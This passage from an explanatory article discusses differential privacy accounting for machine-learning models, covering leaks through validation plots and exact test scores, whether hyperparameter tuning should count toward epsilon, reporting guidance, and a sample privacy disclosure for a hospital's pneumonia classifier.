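Adding noise to a selection doesn't protect privacy if the developer also publishes the exact scores, which is easy to do by accident. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* includes plots of validation accuracy for the worst group during training. Such plots are normal in a research paper, but with sensitive data they would need noise and their own $\varepsilon$.

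Final test accuracy needs the same care. Gong and colleagues report it to one decimal place and describe no added noise. Rounding hides most single-image changes, but not all. With 10,000 test images, one more correct answer can raise the count from 7,844 to 7,845 and the published accuracy from 78.4% to 78.5%.

Adding noise to the test accuracies would change them only slightly. For each dataset, the main results with Noisy SenV contain 26 accuracies, and one test image can affect all of them. Laplace noise of scale 26 on each count of correct predictions would protect an added or removed test image at a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. The noise would typically change each accuracy by 0.26 percentage points on 10,000 images, or 0.65 on EuroSAT's 4,000. Repeated runs of the same method seem to differ by more than that.

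Adding noise to measures of image quality such as FID is harder.

The exact size of a test set can also reveal that someone is in it. If an observer knows that the set contains 4,999 other patients and possibly Alice, a reported size of 5,000 confirms that she is included. The hospital can avoid this by adding separate Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ to the numbers of correct and wrong answers, then calculating accuracy from the two noisy counts. Alice's X-ray changes only one of the counts, so the total privacy loss is still $\varepsilon$.

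### Should research papers count tuning?

Researchers disagree about whether a paper that only compares methods has to include tuning in its $\varepsilon$. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) argues against including it and leaves out its own search for settings, on the grounds that the privacy cost is the same for every method. The paper also admits that "our results leak the privacy of the validation set", and calls this unacceptable for a real learning problem.

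Much of the data in published comparisons is public. MNIST and CelebA have been online for years, so reporting a larger $\varepsilon$ wouldn't protect anyone in them.

Papernot and Steinke call it "not ideal" to tune without privacy before a single private run, because the tuning can leak information about the data. Leaving tuning out of the privacy accounting can also make a comparison between methods unfair, because methods with more settings get more attempts.

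For example, the 2026 paper lists two learning rates, two momentum values and three batch sizes for its version of MNIST, which makes 12 combinations. The methods that give extra weight to groups on which the model performs poorly also have a second learning rate with six values. If the researchers tried every combination, they tried 72 for each of those methods and 12 for ordinary DP-SGD.

Each run had $\varepsilon = 1$. If each one behaves like a single release with Gaussian noise, then at the paper's $\delta$ of roughly $10^{-5}$, 12 composed runs have a total $\varepsilon$ of about 4 and 72 have a total of about 12. The total $\varepsilon$ therefore differs between methods.

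The difference in search size probably doesn't change the paper's main result. The new method classified 75.2% of the worst group correctly and the runner-up 62.8%, and both appear to have had the larger search. DP-SGD got 20.4%, and 60 more attempts are unlikely to close a gap of 55 points. But a search six times as large could decide which method wins in the many papers that report improvements of one or two points. The amount of tuning can differ even more, as when Mohapatra and colleagues compared 40 candidates for DP-SGD with four for DPAdam.

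Leaving tuning out of the reported $\varepsilon$ also misleads people who want to use a method. They see an accuracy reported at $\varepsilon = 1$, but they may have to repeat the search to reach it on new data. A hospital that composed 72 runs would end up with a total $\varepsilon$ near 12. It could reduce that total by using random repetition or tuning on public data, but it may then not reach the published accuracy.

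The sensible compromise is to state two guarantees, one for the final training run and a weaker one that includes the tuning. Google's 2023 guide to private training recommends this. In the earlier example of random repetition with an average of ten runs, the developer would report $\varepsilon = 2.45$ for one run and $\varepsilon = 3.74$ for the whole search, both at $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

For a paper that compares methods on public data, it seems enough to give every method the same number of tuning attempts, publish that number, and say that $\varepsilon$ excludes tuning and checkpoint selection. A developer who releases a model trained on real patients' data should include both in $\varepsilon$.

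The privacy cost of some tuning cannot be calculated. Google's guide gives the example of an engineer who has worked with a dataset for years and picks settings that are probably good. No theorem assigns an $\varepsilon$ to that experience, so the developer can only disclose it.

### What current guidance asks for

Google's guide also has a long list of what to report alongside $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$:

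- whether the guarantee is central, meaning that the developer sees the raw records and protects only what it releases
- which uses of the data the guarantee covers, including any tuning
- what the private procedure outputs, such as one model or every checkpoint
- the unit of privacy and the definition of neighbouring datasets
- the accounting method, and whether its assumptions match the actual training

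The usual privacy analysis of DP-SGD assumes that each example enters each batch independently at random. Many training programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size. Many papers have made the error of training with shuffled batches but reporting the smaller $\varepsilon$ calculated for independent sampling. An auditor can check how the batches are formed in the code that loads the data.

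To make results easier to compare, Mokhtari and colleagues recommend fixing $\varepsilon$ at 1, 3, 5 and 8, naming the accounting method, and grouping results by the public data they use. They also suggest reporting how well a model performs without training on the private data, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0$. Without that baseline, a privately trained model can appear to set a record even though a model trained only on public data already does better.

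Their proposal doesn't require anyone to count the privacy cost of tuning. In their experiments, they searched for the best clipping limit between 0.001 and 10 and mention no privacy cost for that search. They added noise to the average brightness of each colour channel because those averages come from private images, but the best clipping limit can depend on private images too.

Their rule for $\delta$ also allows too large a value. They set $\delta$ to the largest power of ten no greater than $1/n$. For the hospital's 50,000 training patients, that gives $10^{-5}$, or up to 0.5 expected exposures in the worst case, compared with 0.05 at $10^{-6}$. They note that a much smaller $\delta$ often has only a minor effect on $\varepsilon$, so there is little reason to accept one this large.

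A good safeguard is a public leaderboard that marks every result as unverified until someone reproduces it and checks the privacy proof, because published privacy claims can be wrong. Gong and colleagues left the published method DP-Promise out of their benchmark because they believe it doesn't strictly satisfy differential privacy. They didn't test the included methods by attacking them, partly because few such tests suit image generators, but they agree that these tests can reveal coding errors.

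### A disclosure for the hospital's classifier

Suppose the hospital chooses its settings on public X-rays, trains once on its own patients, and selects one of 20 checkpoints by report noisy max. It could publish this statement with the model:

> This pneumonia classifier has a central differential privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ for every patient whose X-ray the hospital used to train, select or test it. Each patient contributed one X-ray, and the guarantee limits the effect of adding or removing that X-ray together with its diagnosis. The hospital assigned each patient to one group at random, independently of all other patients, and planned for about 50,000 training patients, 5,000 validation patients and 5,000 test patients. It chose the network, the preprocessing and all training settings using only the public NIH ChestX-ray14 dataset. It then trained once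 on its own patients with DP-SGD, at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. These values cover all 20 checkpoints and come from Rényi accounting for independently sampled batches, which is how the training program sampled them. The hospital chose one checkpoint by report noisy max on the number of correct validation diagnoses, with Laplace noise of scale 1, which gives $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ for the validation patients. It made no other use of their X-rays and will not release any validation scores. The estimated accuracy on new patients is 90.2%, calculated from noisy counts of correct and wrong test diagnoses at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ for the test patients. The guarantee covers this model and this accuracy figure. If the hospital publishes other models or statistics about the same patients, the privacy losses from those releases will add to the ones stated here.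 The training, selection and testing code is public.
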